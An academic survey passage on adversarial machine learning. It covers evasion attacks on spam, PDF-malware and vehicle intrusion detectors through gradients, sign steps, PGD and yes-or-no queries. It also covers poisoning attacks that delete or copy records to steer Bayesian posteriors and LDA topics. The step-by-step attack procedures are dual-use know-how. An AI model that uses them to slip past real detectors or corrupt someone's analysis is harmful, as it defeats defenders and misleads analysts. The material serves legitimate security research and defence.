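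This descent can get stuck. Suppose there is one feature, with a malicious training record at 0 and a legitimate one at 3, and let $\gamma = 1$, both weights be 1 and $b = 0.1$. An input at −0.5 has a score of 0.88. The score falls to the left, so the attacker moves the input that way, away from both records. As it moves, both similarities fade to zero and the score levels off at 0.1, which still counts as malicious. An input at 3 would have scored −0.90, which counts as legitimate.

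Far from the training data, a classifier's score is close to arbitrary, because training had little reason to shape it there. This is a particular problem for an attacker who works on a substitute model, which may disagree with the real one in such places. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to genuine legitimate inputs:

$$\min_x\; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{legitimate}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x, x_i)}{h}\right)$$

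This term is called the mimicry component. The number $\lambda$ sets its strength and $h$ sets how far its pull reaches. In the one-feature example, a strong enough term draws the input to the right, past the malicious record and on to a feature value of 3, but this route is less direct, so the attacker may need more changes. On images of handwritten digits, a 3 altered without the term barely resembled a 7 even when the classifier took it for one, while adding the term produced a visible blend of the two digits.

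Biggio and colleagues' main experiment was on detecting malicious PDF files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure, and were set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attacker kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized". A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel was somewhat harder to fool. Attackers who trained a substitute model on only 100 files did nearly as well as those who knew the real one.

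Neural networks seemed much harder to fool because the attack was weak. The networks' scores were almost flat away from the boundary, so gradient descent stopped after a few steps. The attack succeeded far more often with the mimicry term.

Biggio and Roli describe a case in which a detector wrongly appeared secure. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDFs past a Gaussian-kernel detector, and they credited the kernel's nonlinearity. But their strategy was suited to linear classifiers. A year later, they used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

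### The sign method and projected gradient descent

Research on neural networks made two simpler versions standard. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, takes a single step. It changes every feature by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the loss on the true label:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big)$$

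If the score is linear, no other attack that changes each feature by at most $\varepsilon$ can do better. With $\varepsilon = 2/3$, the method moves the input (2, 1) to (1.33, 1.67), which is on the boundary. If the score is not linear, the gradient changes as the input moves, and a single step may miss a more effective change.

Suppose the score is $g(x) = x_1 x_2$, the input is (0.2, 1) and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The gradient is (1, 0.2), so the sign method lowers both features and reaches (−0.3, 0.5), where the score is −0.15. But once $x_1$ is negative, raising $x_2$ lowers the score, so the attacker should have raised $x_2$.

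Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(y, f_\theta(x_t))\big)\Big)$$

If a step moves a feature more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to that limit. In the example, ten steps of size 0.1 end at (−0.3, 1.5). The score there is −0.45, three times as far below zero as the sign method's score.

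Kurakin and colleagues used an iterative attack of this kind on deep networks in 2016, and in 2018 Madry and colleagues added random noise to the starting point. Biggio and Roli point out that projected-gradient attacks on other classifiers had appeared earlier. Later studies of Bayesian models reused both the sign method and PGD. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because the search may have stopped at a poor local optimum.

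### Learning the boundary from yes-or-no answers

An attacker doesn't need gradients at all if the system answers enough test inputs. In 2005 Lowd and Meek showed how to recover the weights of a linear classifier from its decisions alone. The attacker starts with one blocked input and one accepted input. In the two-feature example, these could be (2, 1) and (0, 1). The attacker then

1. changes the blocked input's features one at a time to match the accepted one, until the answer flips (here, on the first feature),
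2. finds the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval, which gives (1, 1), and
3. moves the first feature one unit past the boundary, to (0, 1), and measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the answer back.

The second feature has to fall from 1 to −1. Two units of it therefore offset one unit of the first, in the opposite direction, so the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. Each halving takes one query, so extra precision requires few additional queries.

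If the attacker's cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the best attack alters only the feature with the highest ratio of model weight to cost per unit of change. If the second feature's cost per unit were a third of the first's, the attacker would raise the second from 1 to 3 and leave the first unchanged.

This method doesn't work for words, which are either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can affect the outcome is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. However, a spammer can start from a message that gets through, undo every unnecessary change, and replace any two changes with one different change wherever the message still gets through. If all word changes count equally, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

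Lowd and Meek did much better than that guarantee when they attacked two spam filters trained on Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. Choosing from 23,000 English words, the attacker needed a median of 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against logistic regression. The number of changes was never more than 50% above the minimum. The searches took a median of 261,000 test messages for naive Bayes and 119,000 for logistic regression, which an email provider might well notice. When the attacker used only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000 messages, but the changes needed rose to 34 and 12. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the logistic regression runs, the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's answer, and Lowd and Meek left these runs out of the medians.

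Huang and colleagues describe later work that extended query attacks from linear classifiers to any classifier that divides the inputs into two regions, at least one of them convex. The attacker can find a nearly optimal evasion without recovering the whole boundary.

### Good words that work for any message

Spammers send millions of messages, so a list of words that helps every message get through is more useful to them than the best word list tailored to one message. Lowd and Meek compared several ways of building such a general list in their study of good-word attacks. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

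| How the attacker picks words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Best list built from public text, no testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first good words that testing finds | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The strongest words that testing finds | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had used these words so much that the filters treated them, on average, as signs of spam. The best lists chosen without testing against the filter contained words that were common in news articles or Usenet posts but rare in spam. To test words, the attacker first builds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one word at a time and sees which words get it through.

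Before any attack, the logistic regression filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam. It was also easier to fool with tested words because it relied on some very large weights. When it was trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacker needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

Retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found. The attacks initially cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, but after the filters trained on 5,000 messages that included disguised spam, they blocked about as much as before the attacks. The test reused the same word lists, so its result depends on the defender retraining faster than spammers find new words. Retraining on incoming mail also lets an attacker poison the training data, as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. Adding random errors to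 the filter's answers would not help much, since the attacker could repeat each test and average the results.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether feature 1 is above 1.5, and outputs the value stored at the leaf the input reaches. A small change that crosses no threshold has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker has to search over thresholds instead of following the gradient.

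Suppose three one-question trees vote on the input (2, 1). The first votes "malicious" if feature 1 is above 1.5, the second if feature 1 is above 0.5, and the third if feature 2 is below 1.2. All three conditions hold, so the attacker has to change two votes to reverse the majority. Lowering feature 1 to 0.5 changes the first two votes and requires a total change of 1.5. Lowering feature 1 to 1.5 and raising feature 2 to 1.2 changes the first and third votes and requires a total change of only 0.7.

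Real ensembles have far too many combinations to check by hand. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variables represent the input's path through each tree, the constraints keep the paths consistent, and the solver minimises the distance from the original input. The solver either finds the smallest change that works or proves that none exists (*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, 2019), whereas PGD cannot provide such a proof.

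On a digit recognition task, Kantchelian and colleagues found both boosted trees and random forests "extremely susceptible" to evasion. They developed a faster approximate attack and used it to harden boosted trees, with no loss of accuracy, by adding evasive inputs to the training data in each round of boosting. But *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* reports that training against attacks that change few features made the model weaker against attacks that keep the total change or the straight-line distance from the original input small.

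Attackers who can't see inside the trees can attack a differentiable substitute or use a search that needs only the model's outputs. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes two such searches: GenAttack, which evolves inputs with a genetic algorithm, and RayS, which looks for the decision boundary along different directions and doesn't even need the model's confidence. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) reports that researchers had already fooled logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, as well as deep networks.

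On tabular security data, the measured robustness of tree models can depend heavily on the attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, on phishing data. XGBoost had a robustness score of 0.372 under Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores, and 0.977 under ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes to the input. The high ZOO score is weak evidence of security, because small changes to a tree's input usually have no measurable effect on its output. Retraining with extra records made by Square Attack, equal to 25% of the original training set, raised the Square Attack score to 0.755, close to a random forest's 0.769. The ZOO score fell slightly, to 0.928.

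### Changes that leave the input working

The simplest attacks can change every feature freely, but real attackers have to produce a message that people can read or a program that runs. Inserting an object into a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so Biggio and colleagues allowed keyword counts only to increase. The same rule would make evasion much harder in the two-feature example, because the attacker couldn't lower the first feature and would have to raise the second from 1 to 3, a distance of 2 instead of 0.89.

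Even permitted changes can make an attack less effective. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, note that a larger malicious PDF takes longer to transmit and so infects fewer machines. The limit $d_{\max}$ is meant to account for such losses, although a count of altered words or keywords measures them only roughly.

Counts must also be whole numbers, so the attacker can't follow the gradient exactly, but can pick the allowed single change that best matches its direction. Overlapping features, such as short sequences of characters, are harder to handle because editing one character alters several features at once. There may be no real file with the features the attacker wants. The attacker can instead edit the actual file at each step and keep the version whose features come closest to the desired ones.

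These limits don't necessarily protect the detector. Several keywords that helped most in the PDF attack appear mainly in legitimate files and are easy to add to a malicious one. For example, inserting comments raises the count of "/Comment". Spammers can hide a list of good words by copying paragraphs from the web that contain them.

Attacks that respect a system's rules can do more damage than those that don't. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) covers intrusion detectors for the network that connects a vehicle's electronic components. Attacks that altered message content within the network's protocol had a stronger effect on tree-based detectors, whereas gradient attacks were highly effective against deep networks. Gradient attacks sometimes worked on trees too. In isolated cases, mostly with PGD, they got more than 90% of the malicious messages past a decision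 tree, a random forest or XGBoost.

A defender can exploit the fact that the altered input still has to work. If the classifier accepts only inputs close to known legitimate ones, the attacker has to imitate them closely, and a file that must carry malicious code may not be able to. Biggio and Roli report a test of this idea on a robot's vision system, which rejected images whose features, as extracted by a deep network, were far from those of its training data. The rule helped against small changes but caused some extra errors on ordinary images. It no longer worked with larger changes, which could give an image of a detergent bottle the same extracted features as a cup while the bottle still looked like detergent.

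## Which assumptions of the classical attacks fail for a posterior?

The classical attacks make five assumptions about the victim. None holds unchanged for a Bayesian learner, but each has a substitute, and several hold again under variational inference.

| Classical assumption | Its fate | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps one parameter vector | Fails | A posterior in which every record carries a weight |
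| Training minimises a loss | Fails for exact posteriors and MCMC, survives under variational inference | An integral over all parameter vectors |
| The attacker can differentiate through the optimum | Fails as stated, but the substitute agrees with it in large, regular samples | A covariance under the posterior |
| The same model and input always give the same prediction | Weakens | A predictive distribution, often computed with sampling noise |
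| A successful attack raises the error rate | Weakens | Changes to posterior means, spreads, decisions or the whole posterior |

### One parameter vector, found by optimisation

An attacker who targets a classical model can specify the goal as a single parameter value, such as a slope of 0 instead of 2. A posterior is a distribution over many values, so making one bad parameter vector more probable has little effect if thousands of good ones still dominate the average. The attacker has to move probability across much of the parameter space.

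The attacker can do this by controlling how much each record counts. Write $s_i(\theta) = \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$ for the log-likelihood of record $i$ and give the record a weight $w_i$. The weighted posterior is

$$\pi_w(\theta \mid D) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\,\pi(\theta)\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, s_i(\theta)\Big)$$

A weight of 1 keeps the record as it is, 0 deletes it and 2 adds a copy. Fractional weights don't correspond to any real dataset, but they let the attacker take derivatives.

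The assumption that training minimises something also fails. An exact posterior comes from multiplying the prior by the likelihood and normalising, which involves no search for a best value. A Markov chain doesn't search for one either. It keeps moving after it reaches the probable region, and its last state is just one of its samples. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, point out that MCMC is not the solution to an optimisation problem, so earlier approximations for the effect of dropping records from a classical estimate don't directly apply to it. The outer half of the classical two-level problem remains, because the attacker still chooses data to maximise some kind of damage, but the inner half is now an integral instead of a minimisation.

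An attacker could try to differentiate through the sampler step by step, much as back-gradient optimisation differentiates through gradient descent. Nguyen and colleagues describe research on this approach for Metropolis-Hastings, the standard propose-and-accept form of MCMC. The accept-or-reject step makes this difficult. A tiny change in the data usually leaves the decision unchanged but occasionally flips it, so the ordinary derivative of the step is no use. The method also needs a new run of the sampler for each quantity of interest, although it may give less noisy gradients. Nguyen and colleagues instead ignore the sampler and differentiate the posterior average directly.

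### The derivative of a posterior mean

Let $h(\theta)$ be any quantity the attacker cares about, such as one regression coefficient. Its mean under the weighted posterior is a ratio of two integrals:

$$E_w[h] = \frac{\int h(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,e^{\sum_j w_j s_j(\theta)}\,d\theta}{\int \pi(\theta)\,e^{\sum_j w_j s_j(\theta)}\,d\theta}$$

The bottom integral is $Z(w)$. Differentiating either integral with respect to $w_i$ brings down a factor of $s_i(\theta)$, so the derivative of the top is $Z(w)\,E_w[h\,s_i]$ and the derivative of the bottom is $Z(w)\,E_w[s_i]$. The quotient rule then gives

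$$\frac{\partial E_w[h]}{\partial w_i} = E_w[h\,s_i] - E_w[h]\,E_w[s_i] = \mathrm{Cov}_w(h, s_i)$$

The effect of a record on the posterior mean of $h$ is the posterior covariance between $h$ and that record's log-likelihood. Giving a record more weight raises the probability of the parameter vectors that fit it well. If $h$ tends to be high at those vectors, the mean of $h$ goes up.

The identity requires only that $h$ and the log-likelihoods have finite variances under the posterior and that the derivative can pass inside the integral. It is much older than the attacks. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) lists versions going back to Diaconis and Freedman in 1986, mostly from statisticians studying how much a conclusion depended on the choice of prior. Naveiro and colleagues proved it for record weights and used it to build poisoning attacks.

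To use the identity, an attacker

1. draws a few thousand parameter vectors from the posterior,
2. computes $h$ and the log-likelihood of every record at each draw, and
3. takes the sample covariance between $h$ and each record's log-likelihoods.

One run of the sampler therefore gives the derivative for every record, without inverting a Hessian or retraining. Statisticians use the same method for harmless purposes. For example, *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) computes standard errors from these covariances.

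The estimates are noisy. With 1,000 independent draws, the standard error of a covariance is about 4.5% of its value when $h$ and the log-likelihood are almost perfectly correlated, and a larger percentage when the correlation is weak. The same number of correlated MCMC draws gives a less precise estimate. Nguyen and colleagues measure this noise with a form of the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on resampled draws.

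Changing a record's value works in a similar way. The theorem that Giordano and colleagues prove covers any smooth change to the log-likelihood, so if the attacker moves a feature or outcome $x_c$ of one record,

$$\frac{\partial E[h]}{\partial x_c} = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(h, \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_c}\Big)$$

### A worked example with twenty records

Suppose a learner wants to estimate an unknown mean $\mu$ from 20 measurements. The noise has a known variance of 1, the prior for $\mu$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 100, and the measurements average 0.5. Normal priors and normal noise give a normal posterior with variance and mean

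$$v = \frac{1}{20 + 1/100} = 0.04998, \qquad m = v\sum_i x_i = \frac{10}{20.01} \approx 0.50$$

The posterior standard deviation is 0.224, and the central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.06 to 0.94.

An attacker now raises one measurement by 10. The sum goes from 10 to 20, so the posterior mean goes from about 0.50 to 1.00. The variance formula depends on the number of records but not their values, so the learner's reported uncertainty, a standard deviation of 0.224, does not change. The mean has moved by more than two posterior standard deviations, and the new 95% interval, from 0.56 to 1.44, no longer contains the clean estimate.

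The covariance identity gives the same answer. The log-likelihood of a measurement is $-\tfrac12(x_c - \mu)^2$ plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to $x_c$ is $\mu - x_c$. The covariance of this derivative with $\mu$ is the posterior variance, 0.04998, so changing $x_c$ by 10 moves the posterior mean by 0.50. For the spread, take $h = (\mu - m)^2$. Its covariance with $\mu - x_c$ is the third central moment of the posterior, which is zero because a normal distribution is symmetric.

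Deleting a record does change the spread. With 19 measurements the standard deviation is 0.229, and with 21, after copying one, it is 0.218. The same thing happens whichever record the attacker picks. The mean depends on the choice, since the covariance of $\mu$ with a record's log-likelihood works out to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mu, s_i) = v\,(x_i - m)$$

For a measurement of 1.5, this is 0.050, so the identity predicts that deleting the record lowers the mean by 0.050. The true drop is 0.053. The prediction is slightly off because the derivative describes an infinitesimal change in weight, while a deletion reduces the weight from 1 to 0. Removing many records at once can make the error much larger.

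The standard deviation stays unchanged because the learner is assumed to know the noise variance. Suppose instead that it has to estimate the variance, that the clean measurements have a sample variance of 1, and that the attacker raises a measurement that was originally 0.5. The sample variance rises from 1 to 6, and the spread of the posterior for $\mu$ more than doubles, which would be a visible warning. But an attacker who can change every record could instead raise all 20 measurements by 0.5, which moves the mean just as far and leaves the sample variance at 1.

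### The link to classical influence functions

Classical statistics has its own answer to the question of how much one record matters. The influence function is the derivative of a fitted quantity with respect to a record's weight, and it comes from the same argument as the implicit gradient:

$$\frac{\partial h(\hat\theta)}{\partial w_i} = \nabla h(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla s_i(\hat\theta)$$

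Here $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, which is the negative log-likelihood plus any penalty.

In a large, well-behaved dataset, the covariance identity leads to the same formula. The posterior is then close to a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$ with covariance matrix $H^{-1}$, and it is narrow enough that $h$ and $s_i$ are nearly linear where most of its mass lies. The covariance of two linear functions of a normal vector is the product of their gradients with the covariance matrix in between, which here is the right-hand side above.

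Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, work out the next term as well. It involves the curvature of $h$ and of the record's log-likelihood, and it shrinks with the square of the number of records, whereas the leading term shrinks only in proportion to the number. The twenty measurements show what the extra term can contain. For $h = \mu^2$, the exact covariance is

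$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mu^2, s_i) = 2mv\,(x_i - m) - v^2$$

The first part is the classical influence on the square of the estimate. The second part, $-v^2$, is the rate of change of the posterior variance as the record gains weight. The classical formula leaves this part out because a point estimate has no posterior variance.

*The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2023) gives conditions under which the two approaches agree closely enough for its large-sample results to hold. The model may be wrong, but the number of parameters must stay fixed as the data grow. The expected log-likelihood must have a unique maximum and curve downwards in every direction around it. The log-likelihood must be smooth near that maximum, and the prior must not rule out any parameter value.

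With little data, the posterior can be lopsided, and the covariance identity and the classical formula then give different answers. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 7 of 10 spam messages and the learner began with all frequencies equally plausible. For one of the messages containing the word, the covariance identity gives a derivative of 0.0278 for the posterior mean frequency, while the classical formula gives 0.0300, about 8% more. If the word appears in 700 of 1,000 messages, the values are 0.0002998 and 0.0003000.

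The disagreement is more serious when the posterior has several peaks. Suppose it has two narrow peaks of equal probability, at −3 and 3, and that one record's log-likelihood is higher by 1 at the right-hand peak but flat around each of them. A classical model is fitted at one peak, where the slope of the record's log-likelihood is zero, so the record's classical influence is zero. The posterior covariance between the parameter and the record's log-likelihood is $\tfrac14 \times 6 \times 1 = 1.5$. Deleting the record moves the posterior mean from 0 to −1.39, because probability shifts from the right-hand peak to the left. The classical formula doesn't capture this change, since neither peak moves. An attacker using MCMC could also miss it if the chain never crosses between the peaks, because the sample covariance would then be computed from only one of them.

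The third problem is parameters that the data barely determine. Suppose each measurement is $a + b$ plus noise. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount fits the data equally well, so the training loss is flat in that direction, its Hessian has no inverse and the classical influence on $a$ is undefined. The influence is defined for a Bayesian learner with identical independent normal priors on $a$ and $b$. The data give information only about the sum, and by symmetry the posterior mean of $a$ moves half as far as the posterior mean of $a + b$.

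Neural networks have this flatness on a large scale. The usual classical remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, which penalises moving away from the trained weights. Kreer and colleagues instead sample weights around a trained network, using a normal distribution centred on the trained weights to keep the samples nearby, and compute the covariance from those samples. The method works on networks with billions of parameters, and it matched the best classical approximations at predicting the effects of retraining a network on different data. They developed it to trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples, but an attacker could use the same scores to pick examples to delete or copy. Its main weakness is that the sampling can be biased in such networks, and there is no settled theory for how tightly to hold the samples around the trained weights.

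Hierarchical models give each group in the data, such as each school or county, its own parameter. The number of parameters can therefore grow with the data, and the posterior for any one group may never become narrow. Giordano and Broderick show that a variance estimate built from the covariances is then generally inconsistent, meaning that it need not approach the right value however much data arrive. The identity for the derivative is still exact, but the large-sample argument that connects it to the classical theory no longer holds.

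### Predictions that vary and goals other than error

A trained classical model is usually a fixed function, so an attacker who finds an input just past the boundary can expect it to stay there. The same holds for an exact posterior predictive distribution, which is a fixed function of the data and the input. But the assumption can fail for most Bayesian learners, because they approximate this distribution by averaging over a limited number of draws, and a fresh set of draws gives a slightly different answer.

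Suppose the exact posterior average gives an altered email a 0.51 probability of being legitimate, and the filter estimates that average from 100 independent draws whose individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimate then has a standard error of 0.02, so in about three runs out of ten it falls below 0.5 and the email goes to the spam folder. The attacker needs to push the input further past the boundary or accept that the attack sometimes fails. The attacker's gradients also vary from run to run if they are estimated from draws. Naveiro and colleagues prove that their gradient estimates are right on average when the draws are exact and independent, but this guarantee doesn't extend to draws from a Markov chain.

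Prediction error is still a sensible measure of an attack's success when the victim only wants predictions. The attacker can replace the classical validation loss with the negative log of the posterior predictive probability and proceed as before. But many people who fit Bayesian models use the posterior itself, for instance to judge whether a treatment effect is positive, and an attack can change that conclusion while barely affecting the predictions.

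If the measurement example has 2,000 records instead of 20, the posterior standard deviation is 0.022. An attacker who raises 100 of the records by 1 moves the posterior mean by 0.05, which is again more than two standard deviations. If the true mean is 0.5, where the clean posterior is centred, the expected squared error in predicting a new measurement rises only from 1.0000 to 1.0025. A defender who monitors prediction error would see almost no change, yet the learner now assigns a probability of only about 1% to $\mu$ being at or below its true value of 0.5.

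An attacker can also target the stated uncertainty. In a simulated linear regression, Naveiro and colleagues chose which observations to delete or copy to increase the posterior variance of one coefficient. The variance grew more than tenfold, while the posterior mean stayed close to its clean value. Such an attack could make a real effect look inconclusive, and a test that compared only point estimates would miss most of the damage.

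An attacker who aims at an entire target posterior must choose how to measure distance from it. Carreau and colleagues use KL divergence, but Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that comparisons based on KL divergence can mislead an analyst who cares about means or variances. An attack that scores well on one measure may therefore do poorly on another. This problem hardly arises when the attacker's only goal is a higher error rate.

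### Variational inference brings the two-level problem back

Variational inference fits a simple distribution $q_\eta(\theta)$ to the posterior, where $\eta$ holds the numbers that define it, such as its means and variances. The learner still ends up with a distribution over $\theta$, but that distribution is defined by a single best vector, $\hat\eta$, found by optimisation. The classical attack therefore applies again, with $\eta$ in place of $\theta$.

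The first attack of this kind targeted latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a Bayesian model that finds topics in a collection of documents. In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document mixes several topics. The learner infers both the topics and the mixtures using only how often each word occurs in each document. Analysts often read the results as lists of each topic's most probable words, so an attacker might want to make a certain word appear in a list or disappear from one.

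Mei and Zhu (2015), in *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, asked how an attacker could produce chosen topics with the smallest possible change to the documents. Their victim fits LDA by variational inference, so the attack has the familiar two levels. In simplified form, it is

$$\min_{C \in \Phi}\; R\big(\hat\eta(C)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\eta(C) = \arg\min_\eta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\eta \,\|\, \pi(\theta \mid C)\big)$$

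where $C$ is the poisoned collection, $\Phi$ contains the collections the attacker can afford to produce, and $R$ measures how far the resulting topics are from the ones the attacker wants. The implicit gradient tells the attacker how the topics respond to a change in the word counts, and the attacker then changes the counts in the most useful direction. Mei and Zhu's method finds local optima, as the classical attacks do.

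The optimisation also makes the attacker's goal well defined. With the usual symmetric priors in LDA, swapping the labels of topics 3 and 7 gives an equally probable set of parameters, so under the exact posterior every topic has the same average word distribution. An attacker who wants "topic 3" to contain a particular word would have no distinct topic to target. Variational inference settles on one labelling, so the analyst gets a readable list of topics and the attacker can target one of them.

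A trained topic model is also vulnerable to evasion. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *EvaLDA*, changed words in a document after training to alter the topics that LDA assigned to it. Finding the best change is NP-hard, so they used an approximate search. On a collection of papers from the NIPS machine learning conference, replacing 1% of a document's words with similar words moved a chosen topic's rank from 10th to about 7th on average. An attacker could have a practical motive, since some conferences use LDA to match papers with reviewers.

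Giordano and colleagues give the general formula for how a variational approximation responds to a small change in the model or data. The formula contains the inverse Hessian of the KL divergence at $\hat\eta$, and they note that it resembles classical sensitivity formulas. They also show that a point estimate is, loosely speaking, the extreme case of variational inference where the family contains only point masses. In this sense, the classical attack and the attack on LDA apply the same method to families of different richness.

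With the old method, the attacker again needs a well-defined local optimum and an invertible Hessian. Drawing samples from the approximation and using them in the covariance identity instead isn't safe, because the approximation can have the wrong covariances. Suppose the true posterior for two parameters is normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the learner approximates it by two independent normal distributions. The best such approximation has the right means, but its variances are 0.36 and its correlation is zero.

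Suppose a record's log-likelihood rises by 1 for each unit of the second parameter and doesn't depend on the first. Under the true posterior, the record's influence on the mean of the first parameter is 0.8. An attacker who estimates this influence using samples from the approximation would get 0 and dismiss the record as useless. Differentiating through the optimum gives 0.8, which is how far the learner's reported mean would move per unit of weight.

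## Can an attacker steer a whole posterior?

An attacker who shifts one posterior average may unintentionally shift others. If the coefficient for a house's number of rooms falls as planned but the coefficient for its age also jumps, an analyst may recheck the data. Carreau and colleagues therefore let the attacker specify a complete target posterior, including the parts that should not change. The attacker then deletes and copies genuine records to bring the learner's posterior as close to the target as possible.

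### A weight for every record

An attack sets the record weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ to whole numbers, with 0 for a deletion and 2 for an extra copy. Write $\pi_A$ for the target posterior and $\pi_w$ for the posterior that the learner computes from the weighted records. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_w\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i |w_i - 1| \le B, \quad w_i \in \{0, 1, \dots, L\}$$

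The budget $B$ limits the total number of deletions and extra copies, and $L$ limits how often any one record may appear. Most of the experiments set $L = 2$, which allows one extra copy of each record.

The logarithm of the weighted posterior is the log prior plus $\sum_i w_i s_i(\theta)$ minus $\log Z(w)$, where $s_i$ is again the log-likelihood of record $i$. Substituting this into the divergence gives

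$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_w) = \text{constant} - \sum_i w_i\, E_A[s_i] + \log Z(w)$$

The constant collects the terms that don't depend on the weights. The derivative of $\log Z(w)$ with respect to $w_i$ is $E_w[s_i]$, the record's average log-likelihood under the current posterior. The gradient is therefore a difference of two expected log-likelihoods:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial w_i} = E_w[s_i] - E_A[s_i]$$

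If a record fits the current posterior better than it fits the target, this number is positive and the attacker should delete the record. If the record fits the target better, the attacker should copy it.

By the covariance identity, the derivative of $E_w[s_i]$ with respect to $w_j$ is $\mathrm{Cov}_w(s_i, s_j)$, while $E_A[s_i]$ doesn't change. The second derivatives of the objective therefore form a covariance matrix. The objective's curvature in any direction $u$ is the variance of $\sum_i u_i s_i$, which can't be negative, so the objective is convex. If fractional weights were allowed, every local minimum would be a global one, which is an advantage over the classical poisoning problem, where the damage usually has several local maxima. But the weights must be whole numbers, and finding the best whole-number attack is still hard.

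In the earlier example of twenty measurements, suppose that ten are 1.5 and ten are −0.5. The posterior mean is still 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.224. The attacker wants a mean of 0 with the same standard deviation. The divergence from this target starts at 2.5, and the gradient is 0.62 for each measurement of 1.5 and −0.37 for each of −0.5. If the attacker deletes five of the high measurements and copies five of the low ones, the twenty measurements sum to zero and the posterior matches the target exactly.

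### Why the target comes first

Exchanging the two distributions gives the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_A)$. This is an average over the poisoned posterior, so the target's density no longer drops out when the attacker differentiates. The gradient becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}_w\Big(s_i, \sum_j w_j s_j\Big) + \mathrm{Cov}_w\Big(s_i, \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_A}\Big)$$

where $\pi$ is the prior. To estimate the second covariance, the attacker must evaluate the target's density at every draw. With the target first, a sample from the target is enough, and this is why Carreau and colleagues chose that order. The advantage is smaller than it may seem, because a covariance ignores constants. An attacker who knows the target's density up to its normalising constant could use either order.

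The order also affects which mistakes the attacker tolerates. With the target first, the divergence is large if the poisoned posterior gives little probability to values that are likely under the target. An imperfect attack is therefore more likely to leave the posterior too wide than too narrow.

### Relaxing the weights, then rounding them

The main family of attacks first ignores the whole-number requirement. Starting with every weight at 1, the attacker

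1. draws parameter vectors from the current weighted posterior and from the target,
2. averages each record's log-likelihood over both sets of draws and subtracts the target average from the posterior average, which estimates the gradient,
3. moves the weights a short step against the gradient,
4. moves them to the nearest point that respects $B$ and $L$,
5. repeats these steps until the estimated improvement becomes negligible, and
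6. rounds the weights to whole numbers.

The posterior changes at every step of the attack, so the attacker needs new draws each time. Starting each Markov chain from the previous step's draws shortens the warm-up. One variant of the attack uses Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales the steps. Another estimates the covariance matrix of the log-likelihoods and uses it for curvature information.

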